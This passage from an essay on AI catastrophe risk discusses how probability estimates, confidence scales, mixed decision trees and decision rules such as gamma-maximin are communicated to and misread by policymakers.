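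Numbers don't always prevent such misunderstandings. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the probability of catastrophe at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate was about a thousandth of hers. They think most people sort very small and very large probabilities into loose categories. In their view, experts put numbers on vague fears, and policymakers then interpret those numbers as vague fears again.

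Khan's mistake is easier for others to correct than Kennedy's. Anyone who heard Khan's 15 per cent could object that it is a high risk, but only someone who knew about the 30 per cent could have corrected Kennedy.

A mixed tree is harder to read, because readers have to keep likelihood separate from the quality of the evidence. Most people would give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads and be very confident in that figure. Friedman and colleagues found that foreign policy analysts often treat probability and confidence as the same thing. A 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the presidential election included a scale of probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The agencies said they had "high confidence" or "moderate confidence" in each conclusion, and readers had to guess how likely the agencies thought it was.

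The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has tried hardest to separate probability from confidence. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, grades the evidence and how far experts agree about it.

Readers often misunderstand even the first scale. In experiments led by the psychologist David Budescu, people who read sentences from the panel's reports typically took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent, even when they could look up the definition. Their interpretations were closer to the definition when the sentence itself included the numbers. A planner who describes a branch as "likely" should therefore print the probability beside the word.

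Officials sometimes fear that admitting a figure is uncertain will reduce public trust in it. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, adding a numerical range to statistics on subjects such as unemployment reduced readers' trust only slightly. A verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced it more.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish ranges, but those readers saw a range for a quantity that already had a definite value. A range of probabilities for an event in 2040 is harder to understand, and people might respond to it differently.

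None of these studies tested Belief, Plausibility or mixed trees on forecasters or officials, so the hope that familiar words will make these measures easy to understand is untested. Lohn wrote in May 2026 that nobody seemed to have explored Belief and Plausibility for AI risk yet. The familiar words could also mislead people. A minister who hears that a catastrophe has a "Plausibility of 0.9" may well take this as a 90 per cent chance.

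Readers could misunderstand the government's mixed tree in similar ways. Some would average the 0.6 and the 0 and get the 0.3 that the government had declined to publish. Others would remember only the 0.6.

Researchers could measure how common these mistakes are by giving each of three groups of officials a different form, then asking them how likely a large loss is, what their answer depends on and what the government should do. Until someone runs this experiment, there is no good reason to think a mixed tree passes this test better than a single number with a sentence of explanation.

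### Choices the author would defend

An accurate forecast of the wrong quantity can still lead to a bad decision. Harford retells a story about planners at a major mainframe manufacturer who had carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been exactly right, but they had not seriously considered whether this power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. A tree with a branch for laptops and consoles would have helped them, even without probabilities.

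Harford suspects that exchanging probabilities of doom may likewise be a way to avoid discussing how to regulate AI and protect people from it.

A single probability can also hide the forecaster's assumptions about what people will do. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. Governments would try to divert it, and somebody sure they would succeed could put the probability of an impact near zero. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that nobody needs to divert the asteroid.

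Similarly, three participants lowered their forecasts because governments had begun to respond, but their lower forecasts were not a reason for governments to do less. A tree with a decision node avoids this confusion by showing the risk separately for each policy.

The reader thought this problem made probabilities useless for AI risk, because it is unclear what AI development without safety work would look like. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. This makes the policies at the decision node hard to define, but governments can still compare specific measures, such as a licensing law, with their current plans.

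Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about decisions based on expected harm. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction counts as 80 million expected deaths, so a guess at the probability could justify extreme measures. They think governments should instead choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, saying these would probably increase the risk.

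Aryeh Englander replied to the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom, because they argue that a liberal state should not do so on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a serious political argument about who should have to prove their case, but it does not make the risk any smaller.

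An example shows how much depends on this burden. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and some measure would halve its probability. The measure is worth up to 0.5 units at the sceptics' initial probability of 0.1 per cent, and up to 125 units at the concerned group's 25 per cent. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether to adopt the measure if it cost between 0.5 and 125 units.

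A planner who kept the whole range from 0.1 to 25 per cent would face the same dispute. Under maximality, both buying and refusing the measure would be acceptable at any price between 0.5 and 125. A planner using gamma-maximin would pay almost 125, because that rule uses only the worst probability in the range. Critics who want governments to stop relying on uncertain numbers may not like how much a cautious government would spend if it used an honest range.

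Some of the sceptics in the study would have set the threshold elsewhere. One called a 1 per cent risk "a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response. A minister who saw only the two groups' probabilities would have overestimated their disagreement about policy. Asking forecasters which measures they would support, as well as asking for their probabilities, would show directly how much they disagree about policy.

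Mixed trees have the opposite weakness, because people can use the same tree to defend incompatible choices. When the average loss without adaptation is 20 units, for example, preparing is worthwhile only if institutions do not adapt. Officials who want to prepare can cite the branch where institutions do not adapt, while those who want to wait can cite the other, and the tree rules out neither choice. A government could also choose its decision rule after seeing which one favours the policy it already wanted.

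Publishing the rule before the analysis would make this harder. The government could also publish the tree with its threshold, which here is a two-thirds probability of adaptation. If it then waited to keep the average cost down, the public could ask why it thought adaptation was more likely than that.
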